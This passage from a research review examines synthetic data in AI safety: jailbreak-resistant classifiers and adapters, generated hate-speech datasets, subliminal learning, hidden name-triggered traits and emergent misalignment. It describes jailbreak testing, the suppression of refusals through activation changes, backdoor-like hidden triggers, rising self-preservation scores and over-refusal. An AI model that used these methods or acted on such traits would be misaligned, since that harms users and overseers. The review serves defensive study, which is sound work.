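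| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows that the rebuilt 2025 design already refused only 0.073% of queries, so the drop from that design is only about a third. The final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

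The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it depends on very few discoveries. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final version is probably more robust, but the result could be due to chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The bounty programme had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

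Errors by the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than errors by two external classifiers, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's caught more attacks than either alone. Some failures must therefore come from how a particular classifier processes the data, and a developer can reduce these without generating new data. If the data omits a topic, however, every classifier trained on it would have the same gap.

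### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) use generated data to train small add-on modules that change the assistant's answers instead of blocking them. The original model's weights stay unchanged. Their first modules were trained on harmful requests that had failed and jailbreaks that had succeeded, but worked poorly against jailbreaks outside the training data. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues earlier fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code.

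Lowet and Kurzeja then adapted the data recipe from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* and trained on examples of ethical conduct, with no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 produced the examples in four steps:

1. It extracted principles from individual sections of Claude's 2026 constitution.
2. It invented scenarios that put each principle under pressure, such as a reasonable goal that someone could reach by evading oversight.
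3. It drafted a conversation in which a user asks for advice, or a story about an AI character. For conversations, it also rewrote the prompt to be more realistic and answered again with the relevant section of the constitution in view.
4. It scored each document for quality and for consistency with the constitution. A program removed low-scoring documents and any that mentioned Claude or Anthropic.

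This yielded about 18,000 documents, nine tenths of them stories. As a control, the researchers ran nearly the same pipeline on a handbook about careful work, which another Claude model had written. The handbook imitates the constitution's structure and tone but contains no ethics, and its scenarios are about subjects such as gardening and travel. If both sets of documents change a model in the same way, the cause is probably the style of the generated text or fine-tuning itself, not the constitution's values.

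The researchers trained one module on each set and subtracted the control:

new weights = W + α · (B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

W is one of the model's weight matrices. Each product BA is the change a module has learned, where C marks the constitution module and K marks the control. α sets the strength. Because B and A are small, the combined adapter has only about 426,000 trainable parameters, for a model with more than four billion parameters. A company could raise α when a user seems to be attempting a jailbreak, without retraining the model or ending the conversation.

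The control module alone made the model easier to attack in most tests. The benefit of subtracting it seems unlikely to have come just from reversing this harm, because applying the control module with its sign reversed also weakened the defences.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, averaged over three training runs. The adapter's figures combine the baselines and the changes that Lowet and Kurzeja report.

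| Test | Original model | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt jailbreaks that succeeded, average of four types | 35% | 4% |
| Crescendo, a multi-turn attack: success rate | 99% | 75% |
| ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack: success rate | 95% | 59% |
| Simulated office tasks in which the model leaked information | 39% | 3% |
| XSTest's harmless questions refused | 5% | 24% |
| OR-Bench's harder harmless prompts refused | 76% | 85% |
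| Programming tasks solved | 46% | 25% |
| Correct use of software tools | 78% | 64% |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 74% | 70% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 96% | 94% |

The adapter's protection against unfamiliar single-prompt attacks is impressive, given that the training data contained none. A safety instruction in the system prompt also helped, but unlike the adapter, it stopped working when the researchers inserted long passages from a 1908 book about horses before the attack. The adapter also did better than the instruction against multi-turn attacks, though most of those still succeeded.

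Lowet and Kurzeja call the adapter's drawbacks moderate, which seems to understate them, since it nearly halved the number of programming tasks solved. Results also varied widely across the three training runs. The adapter that best resisted multi-turn attacks refused about 40% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 12% and 21% for the other two, so some of its protection probably came from a general tendency to refuse.

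The leak test counted a leak only if the model carried it out with a software tool. A second kind of module, which adjusts the model's activations, cut leaks to about 15% when trained only on the careful-work documents, but it also reduced correct tool use by 33 percentage points. Some of the apparent gain in ethics may therefore have been a loss of competence. The weight-based control barely changed the leak rate, which makes the table's result more convincing.

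Effects on three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters, and the researchers did not compare the adapters with training a whole model on the same documents.

### What the constitutions cover

A filter trained on a list of harms can't be expected to block others. The chemical-weapons filter was even trained on examples that classed phishing as harmless for its purposes. That is sensible if the assistant's own training or another filter covers phishing, but a danger missing from every list may pass through every filter. It may also go untested, as can happen with subjects outside an assistant's written policy.

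An expert can spot omissions more easily in a written list of topics than in ToxiGen, where the choice of topics was implicit in hundreds of demonstrations. To correct a constitution, a developer adds the missing topic, generates new examples and retrains the filter. The same process reduced false positives in early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, who added harmless topics that a previous filter had wrongly blocked.

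Anthropic has had to correct its more recent filters both for missing jailbreaks and for blocking harmless requests. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic added the classifier only after the technique had prompted US export controls. A month later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology.

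Asking a broader question about real conversations is one way to look for omissions. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude state, after each response, what kind of harm, if any, the conversation involves. Since June 2026, this has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped improve its other classifiers. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is measured against that classifier's labels, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss.

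The adapters have no list of forbidden topics, but their training can also have effects that nobody would predict from the constitution. The constitution's scenarios were designed to counter extreme action by an AI in its own interests. In simulated audits, however, modules trained on the constitution alone raised the model's self-preservation score from 2.0 to between 3.1 and 4.1 on a ten-point scale, where higher is worse. Subtracting the control removed most of the increase. The audit had only ten scenarios for this behaviour, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 wrote the training documents and judged the audits, so the documents and judgments may share blind spots.

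## Generated toxic text tested against human-written text, 2024 to 2026

Hartvigsen and colleagues did not compare training on ToxiGen with training on a similar amount of human-written text. Other researchers have since made that comparison for classifiers and for detoxification, in which a model rewrites an abusive sentence in neutral language without changing its meaning. Training on human-written toxic text usually worked better when there was enough of it. But the gap was often small, and the researchers' explanations for it do not always fit their own results.

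### Which half of a pair the model writes

A detoxification model learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one neutral. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether language models can write the toxic half. They took the neutral sentences from ParaDetox, an English dataset of human-written pairs, and had five models turn them into toxic ones. Models trained as assistants usually refuse to do this, so the researchers altered their internal activations to suppress refusals. They then fine-tuned BART, a model suited to rewriting, on each set of pairs and tested it on human-written toxic sentences from ParaDetox.

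The main measure, J, combines three scores between 0 and 1: how free of toxicity the new sentence is, how close it stays to the original meaning, and how fluent it is. The usual version multiplies the three scores for each sentence and averages the results, so a sentence that scores 0.8 on each gets only 0.51.

| Who wrote the toxic half | Distinct insults in the training data | Distinct insults left after detoxification | J |
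|---|---|---|---|
| People | 390 | 34 | 0.481 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 342 | 45 | 0.434 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 293 | 37 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 320 | 45 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 367 | 36 | 0.455 |
| Cogito v1, 8B | 310 | 36 | 0.459 |

The generated sets lowered J by 5% to 11%. When the models started from negative film reviews instead of ParaDetox sentences, J fell by 25% to 33%, to a low of 0.322. BART still removed nearly as much toxicity, but the similarity score fell from 0.63 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Pletenev and colleagues think that adding abuse to an already negative text distorts its meaning. But film reviews also differ from the test sentences in subject and style, whereas the human-written pairs came from the same dataset as the test. Nobody wrote toxic versions of the reviews by hand, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the generators and how much from the change of source,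 which makes the matched comparison in the table fairer.

Pletenev and colleagues blame the gap on a narrow vocabulary of insults and say that diversity in the training data clearly correlates with performance, but their figures don't support this. The larger Llama model used only 293 distinct insults, yet BART left 37 untreated after training on its sentences, close to the 34 it left after training on human text. The smaller Llama model used 342, and BART left 45 untreated. Across all eleven training sets, including those made from film reviews, the correlation between the two counts is about −0.12. Among the ten generated sets, it is slightly positive, so a wider vocabulary went with marginally worse results.

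Repetition doesn't explain the gap either. Qwen3-32B used one swearword more than 15,000 times, which is 56% of all uses of its five most common insults. The equivalent share is 42% in the human data and 41% in the smaller Llama model's data. Yet BART did better with Qwen3-32B's sentences than with those from that Llama model.

How an insult fits into its sentence may matter more. In one published example, a person wrote "i would vote the s\*\*t out of you", while the generated version adds a swearword before "cast my vote". Deleting one word cleans up the generated sentence, but the human one has to be rephrased. If most generated sentences can be fixed by deletion, they give BART few examples of rephrasing to learn from. Pletenev and colleagues did not test this.

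The paper also describes a "human evaluation", but the judge was GPT-4.1. Excluding ties, it chose the output of the model trained on human text in 51% to 62% of comparisons, and the lower figure is close to chance.

In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) collected toxic sentences that people had written in German, Spanish, French and Russian, and used nine open models to write only the neutral versions. For each sentence, a program kept the version with the highest product of non-toxicity and similarity to the original, which produced 4,000 pairs per language. They then fine-tuned a multilingual model, mT0-XL, either on these pairs or on MultiParaDetox, a human-written dataset with only 400 public pairs each for German, Spanish and Russian, and none for French.

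The larger generated set clearly scored higher than the human pairs, raising J for Spanish from 0.34 to 0.47. The comparison at equal size is less certain because the paper gives two different sets of J scores. In its breakdown by metric, 400 generated pairs beat 400 human pairs by 0.04 to 0.08. In its comparison with other systems, which averages over ten subsets of the generated data, the lead is 0.058 for Spanish, 0.014 for German and 0.003 for Russian. The averaged scores are probably more reliable, and they suggest that much of the benefit came from having ten times as many pairs.

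The selection step also favoured the generated data, since non-toxicity and similarity are two of the three components of J. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o rated the outputs of the model trained on all the generated pairs better in 59% of cases, and those of the model trained on the human pairs better in 19%. These results cover only explicit toxicity.

The two studies' results probably differ because the halves of a pair serve different purposes. The neutral half is an example of what the detoxifier should write, so any good paraphrase will do. The toxic half has to resemble what real users will write, so artificial wording does more harm there.

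### Rewriting or enlarging a dataset

In *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024) used a language model to rewrite English datasets of abusive language, then trained classifiers on the rewritten posts. They wanted to remove the link to the original posts, which are hard to share because of legal and platform restrictions. They inspected the rewritten texts and confirmed that the originals could no longer be found online. The classifiers did about as well as those trained on the original posts, and sometimes better. They also seemed more robust on other datasets.

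Rewriting can therefore remove a post's traceable wording without removing what a classifier needs to learn. Someone must still collect and label the original posts, and rewriting them is unlikely to add kinds of abuse missing from the collection.

Earlier, Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, had tested the more ambitious approach of generating additional examples. They found that it did not reliably help on four English datasets, and that the generated text had unpredictable effects on lexical bias, a classifier's tendency to treat particular words as signs of abuse.

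One possible reason is that generators trained to be safe write weak examples of hate. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) avoid this by using a language model only for neutral sentences. Small neural networks of an older type write the toxic ones, one for each category of abuse. These networks train against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish real posts in each category from generated text.

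Training alternates between two losses for a generated sentence g:

toxicity step: loss = the highest cosine similarity between g and any of the neutral sentences

authenticity step: loss = 1 − D(g)

Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the sentences' meanings. If g has similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 to three neutral sentences, the loss is 0.6, and training pushes g away from the closest sentence. D(g) is the discriminator's estimated probability that g is a real post in the intended category. The authenticity step is essential because an off-topic or nonsensical sentence can also be far from neutral remarks about a subject.

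Li and colleagues tested the method by keeping half of the training data from each of four hate speech datasets and replacing the other half in various ways. The table gives F1 for the hateful categories, averaged over the four datasets.

| What filled the gap | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| The original toxic posts | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Remaining posts, translated into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
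| New posts by Mistral, shown five real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| New posts by GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| New posts by GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |

Both classifiers did worse overall with GPT-4.1's posts than without them. Most of the decline was on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, where BERT's score fell from 34.6 to 26.0. On a dataset of racist and sexist tweets, GPT-4.1's posts raised BERT's score from 68.1 to 71.8. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made the GPT models' posts too mild, but they did not report how toxic those posts were. The paper's link for GPT-4.1 leads to the small "nano" version, so the model's limited ability could be another reason.

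ToxiGAN's text worked about as well as the original toxic posts, a strong result for such small generators. But it beat translating real posts into German and back by only about one point. The test posts also came from the same datasets as the training posts, so the experiment doesn't show whether ToxiGAN's text would help detect hate from another source.

### PersonaHate: many speakers, generators and judges

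*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to make generated hate more varied, gives the generator a different speaker to imitate each time. The researchers started with long, hostile posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. GPT-4o wrote a description, or persona, of the sort of person likely to have written each post. Removing near-duplicates left 257,473 personas, and the researchers added 200,000 general ones from an existing collection. A program then repeatedly picked the persona least similar to those already chosen, until it had 2,285.

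Eight generators wrote short statements in the voice of each persona about each of 34 groups, once with a positive attitude and once with a negative one. Each generator received 155,380 prompts. After the researchers removed refusals and fragments, 791,283 texts remained.

Six models classified each text, which counted as hateful if at least four of them labelled it that way. Only 13.9% of the texts met this threshold. Half of the prompts had asked for positive views, but even if all the hateful texts came from the other half, most of the negative statements were probably not hateful. If Zhang and colleagues had taken the labels from the prompts, as ToxiGen did, a large share of the "hateful" labels would have been wrong.

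For training, the researchers drew up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of non-hateful ones, for a total of 67,452 texts. Only two groups, atheists and heterosexual people, had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts.

### What refusals do to the data

The eight generators contributed very unequally. In the table, the last column follows from the other two and from the number of prompts.

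| Generator | Prompts that yielded a usable text | Texts judged hateful | Approximate number of hateful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1,200 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 18,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 16,900 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 18,500 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 21,300 |
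| Llama 3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 28,800 |

Safety training narrowed the data because Claude and Gemini mostly refused to write hateful texts, while GPT-4o-mini usually complied but wrote mild ones. These three commercial models together supplied about 5% of the hateful texts. The hateful half of the data therefore comes almost entirely from five small open models, with over a quarter of it from Llama alone.

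Because of this imbalance, a classifier could also learn to use a text's style as a clue to whether it is hateful, as seems to have happened with ToxiGen's decoding methods. The three commercial models wrote about 23% of the texts judged not hateful. If the training set has similar proportions, text in their style is roughly four times as common among the harmless examples as among the hateful ones. Drawing as many hateful as harmless texts from each generator would remove this clue, but would make the dataset smaller or less varied.

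Personas did reduce refusals. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of direct requests and 30% of those with a persona, but Claude still refused 88% of requests with a persona. Personas also made GPT-4o-mini's texts more varied in meaning. However, personas based on 4chan posts produced hateful text about three times as often as general personas. Much of the hateful text therefore still imitates posts from one forum between 2016 and 2019.

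### How good are the labels?

Three people read each of 400 texts. The judges' label matched the readers' majority label on 87% of the texts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. The average kappa between pairs of readers was lower, at 0.41.

On the 281 texts where all three readers agreed, the judges chose the same label 98% of the time. On the other 119, they matched the majority of readers only about 61% of the time, not much better than guessing. The labels are therefore dependable for clear cases. Zhang and colleagues chose texts from every level of agreement among the judges, so the full dataset, which has more clear cases, is probably more accurate than the 87% measured on these 400 texts.

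The voting rule counts 87,602 texts as harmless even though two or three of the six judges labelled each of them hateful. These doubtful texts make up about 13% of the harmless pool. Some are presumably implicitly toxic, meaning hateful without using hateful words, and a classifier trained on them learns to treat such remarks as harmless. Four of the judges were also generators, which could make the panel less likely to flag the kind of prejudice that those models write.

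The texts were not entirely convincing either. Readers took 59% of them for human writing, compared with 78% of real posts from HateXplain.

### Gains by benchmark

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers and language models on the balanced set and tested them on four benchmarks. HateBenchSet consists of text generated by older language models and covers the same 34 groups as PersonaHate. People wrote the posts in the other three: HateXplain, a set of tweets known as Davidson, and Measuring Hate Speech (MHS). The table gives F1 before and after fine-tuning.

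| Model | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 63.5 → 65.0 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 71.8 → 70.8 | +4.3 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 63.7 → 65.7 | 71.9 → 74.6 | 71.8 → 69.2 | +2.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 72.4 → 69.2 | 82.3 → 81.3 | 66.7 → 70.8 | +2.1 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 71.7 → 74.1 | 90.8 → 84.6 | 68.8 → 70.1 | +0.5 |
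| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 69.3 → 77.1 | 74.4 → 82.6 | 60.8 → 68.0 | +7.7 |

The first four models had already learned to detect abuse from human-written text. On average, PersonaHate raised their scores by 8.3 points on the model-written benchmark but by only about half a point on the human-written ones. Detoxify-BERT, for example, gained 11.4 points on HateBenchSet and 1.5 on HateXplain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the new data complements existing hate speech data, though for these four models it helped mainly with hate written by other language models.

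Cardiff-RoBERTa's score on the Davidson dataset fell 6.2 points from 90.8. The classifier had been trained on 13 English hate speech datasets, possibly including Davidson, so earlier exposure to the test data may have raised its original score. Even so, a platform that retrained it to catch generated hate would have made it worse at classifying tweets like those in Davidson, and would not have seen the loss in the average score, which rose by half a point.

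Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the filter screens. The gains on HateBenchSet are valuable for a filter on a chatbot's output, because model-written text is the right test there, but they are weak evidence of how well a filter will perform on social media posts.

Llama-3.1-8B provides stronger evidence for PersonaHate. Its average F1 rose from 70.7 to 78.4, with gains of 7 to 8 points on every benchmark, whether the text was human-written or generated. But Llama had not been trained specifically to detect hate speech, so some of the improvement may come from learning the task itself, such as where to draw the line between hate and rudeness. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, rose from 9.1 to 67.4, and most of that gain must come from learning the task. To measure what the generated text contributed, the researchers would have needed to fine-tune Llama on an equal number of human-written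 posts.

A rough substitute is to compare different classifiers. DeBERTa-v3, trained only on PersonaHate, averaged 73.7 on the three human-written benchmarks. LFTW-RoBERTa, trained on sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier, averaged 73.8, and Cardiff-RoBERTa averaged 77.1. The underlying models differ, so this is not a controlled test, but it suggests that a developer can now train a respectable detector without human-written hate speech. The same DeBERTa model scored about 15 points higher on the model-written HateBenchSet.

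### Does variety help?

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that model-written text generally has a less varied vocabulary than human text. Using several generators is an obvious remedy, which Zhang and colleagues tested by training DeBERTa-v3 on subsets of their data. The scores in their paper's prose don't match those in its tables. The averages below come from its table of size-matched subsets, which is consistent with its significance tests.

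| Training texts | Generators | Groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4 |

Using more generators improved results by 6.3 points with 2,000 texts and by 4.0 points with 10,000. This is good evidence against relying on a single generator.

The benefit of covering more groups is less certain. The researchers attribute 10.2 points to it, but that figure comes from comparing 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34. When both sets had 10,000 texts, going from five groups to 34 added 2.3 points. In another experiment with all eight generators, 20,000 texts about ten groups scored 74.3 and 34,000 texts about 17 groups scored 75.6, both below the 76.4 from 10,000 texts about five groups. The choice of groups may have mattered as much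 as the number. The full set of 67,452 texts scored 77.6.

Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, examined how generated data affects classification for groups that existing datasets neglect, such as targets of ableism and ageism. Performance differed greatly between groups, which an average can hide. Simpler ways of enlarging a dataset sometimes improved classification more than state-of-the-art language models did.

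### New topics and other languages

Generated text is most useful where few human examples exist. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using their method to produce 540 labelled texts on six newer topics, including hostility over face masks, vaccines and Russia's war in Ukraine. Training on these texts raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 61.0 to 76.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa's from 61.1 to 72.7. The best commercial model in the test, GPT-4o-mini, scored 69.8 without extra training.

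Some commercial models missed nearly all the hate on certain topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the hate about masks, perhaps because it used a definition limited to attacks on protected groups. Training on the 540 texts may therefore have taught the smaller models the benchmark's broader definition as well as new vocabulary. Either would help a moderator who needs a filter within days of a new event, before anyone has labelled real posts.

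Results in other languages are more sobering. Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, trained classifiers for Hindi and Vietnamese on 450 harmless posts and 100 hateful ones, then added between 50 and 350 more hateful examples. These were either real posts or came from one of three methods:

- Machine translation of English hate speech.
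- Translation with substitution, which replaces the people and groups under attack with local ones from a list compiled by native speakers.
- Generation by BLOOM, a multilingual language model, after reading five real posts.

In Hindi, adding 300 real posts raised F1 from 84.5 to 88.5. Adding 300 substituted posts instead raised it to 85.8, 300 of BLOOM's posts raised it to 84.9, and 300 plain translations lowered it slightly. In Vietnamese, only one of the 21 combinations of method and amount beat the starting score of 64.3, and only by 0.2 points. Adding 200 real posts raised the score to 67.4.

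Khullar and colleagues also tested the classifier on Hindi posts from another source. It scored 50.8 with no added posts. Adding translated posts lowered the score to between 41 and 46, substituted posts lowered it by about as much, and BLOOM's posts left it almost unchanged, at 51 to 52. Substitution had looked like the best method for Hindi on the original test, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen a method that made the filter worse on the new source. Adding more real posts from the original source did not help on the new source either, which suggests that relying on a single source was part of the problem, whether the added posts were real or generated.

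The gap persists with generators newer than BLOOM, which is an old and fairly small model. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared synthetic and human-labelled data across many languages and several classification tasks. The two did about equally well up to about 100 training examples. After that, models trained on human-labelled data kept improving, while those trained on synthetic data levelled off. With 400 examples, the gap was up to 10% in languages with little or moderate digital text and up to 5% in well-resourced ones.

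Generated data therefore falls furthest behind in the languages where developers need it most. Developers with only a few dozen real examples can still use it to build a first filter. After that, labelling a few hundred more real posts is likely to help more than generating thousands, and developers can also use those posts to test whether the filter works on what people write in that language.

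## Faults that harmless-looking generated data can carry, 2025 to 2026

Reading a generated dataset closely can reveal wrong labels and repeated phrases. Since 2025, researchers have described faults that reading does not reveal, because every example looks harmless or because the harm comes from how a model combines the examples in training.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. Cloud and colleagues first described this in 2025, for animal preferences and misalignment (a tendency towards harmful or hostile conduct). In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment with small open models.

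The "teacher" is an ordinary model with an added instruction, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." It continues lists of random numbers, and a program discards any reply that isn't a correctly formatted list. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data in the original study. The "student" is a copy of the same model without the instruction. The researchers fine-tune it on the remaining lists and then ask it for its favourite animal. A control student trains on lists that the model wrote without the instruction.

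In the replication, each student trained on 10,000 lists. The most striking result was in a new test with politicians, where a Qwen model trained on lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But the effect varied widely. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists expected to make it name them more often. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers did.

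Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from control lists. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a filter for mentions of pandas would catch nothing because the lists don't contain any.

### Why the shared starting point matters

The theoretical argument concerns a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. Suppose training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, that step is

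student's step = η · JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs, unless the teacher's shift has no effect on the outputs.

Take a model with two weights and one output. The output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. If the teacher's weights shifted by 3 and −1, its output rose by 1. With η at 0.1, the student's weights move by 0.1 and 0.2. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's and teacher's shifts is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the step as a whole still points towards the teacher. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the guarantee would fail.

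As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the proof covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed towards better digit recognition, though only very slightly. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10%, and the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

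Most language-model teachers get their trait from an instruction, which leaves their weights unchanged, so the proof does not directly apply to them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for these cases. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. In learning to predict those numbers, the student learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Replacing the student's activations along that direction with the original model's removed over half of the acquired preference. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

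### How much should developers worry?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small add-on, like the constitutional adapters. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in only 13%, close to the original model's 9%.

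Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank training (LoRA). This is good evidence that a developer who trains all of a model's weights faces less risk. But some of the clearest original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not say how that service works. Many developers use LoRA because it costs less than training all the weights.

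Generated data can also pass on traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models trained on number lists picked up a teacher model's habit of answering in French after a female name, though to a lesser degree than the teacher. The lists contained no names or French.

Safety training often meets the condition of a shared model, since in Constitutional AI and Self-Align a model learns from text written by itself or a closely related model. Using a generator from another family should reduce the risk, though *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites work in which ordinary-language text carried a trait between different architectures. Rewording the data may also help, because shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in experiments cited by *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). A developer still needs to know which model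 wrote the data and what instructions it had, because the text will not show either.

### When clean data brings out the fault

Testing a suspicious dataset by training on it alone can also miss the problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German for 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and for none that did not.

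The paper explains this with a simple regression model. In the 5,000 lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so training can attribute the German trait to either. It tends to attribute the trait to the task, so the effect doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

Clean data of a different kind did not produce the effect on its own. Safety datasets often pair harmful examples with closely matched harmless ones, as XSTest does, and for good reason. But Clarke and colleagues show that such contrasts can also teach a model exactly when to misbehave if some of the examples carry a hidden trait.

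### Emergent misalignment

Training on generated examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting behaviour and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

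Two control datasets help to identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it behaved normally. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and models trained on it also seemed normal. Betley and colleagues suggested that secretly giving a user insecure code implies a malicious assistant, whereas giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

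In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found more misalignment in the second control than the first test had shown. They repeated the test with wording that resembled the training prompts, for instance by saying that the answer was for a class. They also tested a common remedy, which is to train models on a mixture of bad and harmless data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

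| Training data | Model | Standard questions | Questions that resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a stated good purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code for a stated good purpose | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% to 0.4% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
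| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |

For the mixtures, the only cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string. A developer who ran only the standard questions would conclude that mixing in harmless chats had solved the problem, when it had mostly confined the problem to certain prompts. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in, but did not remove the problem completely.

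### Replications and remedies

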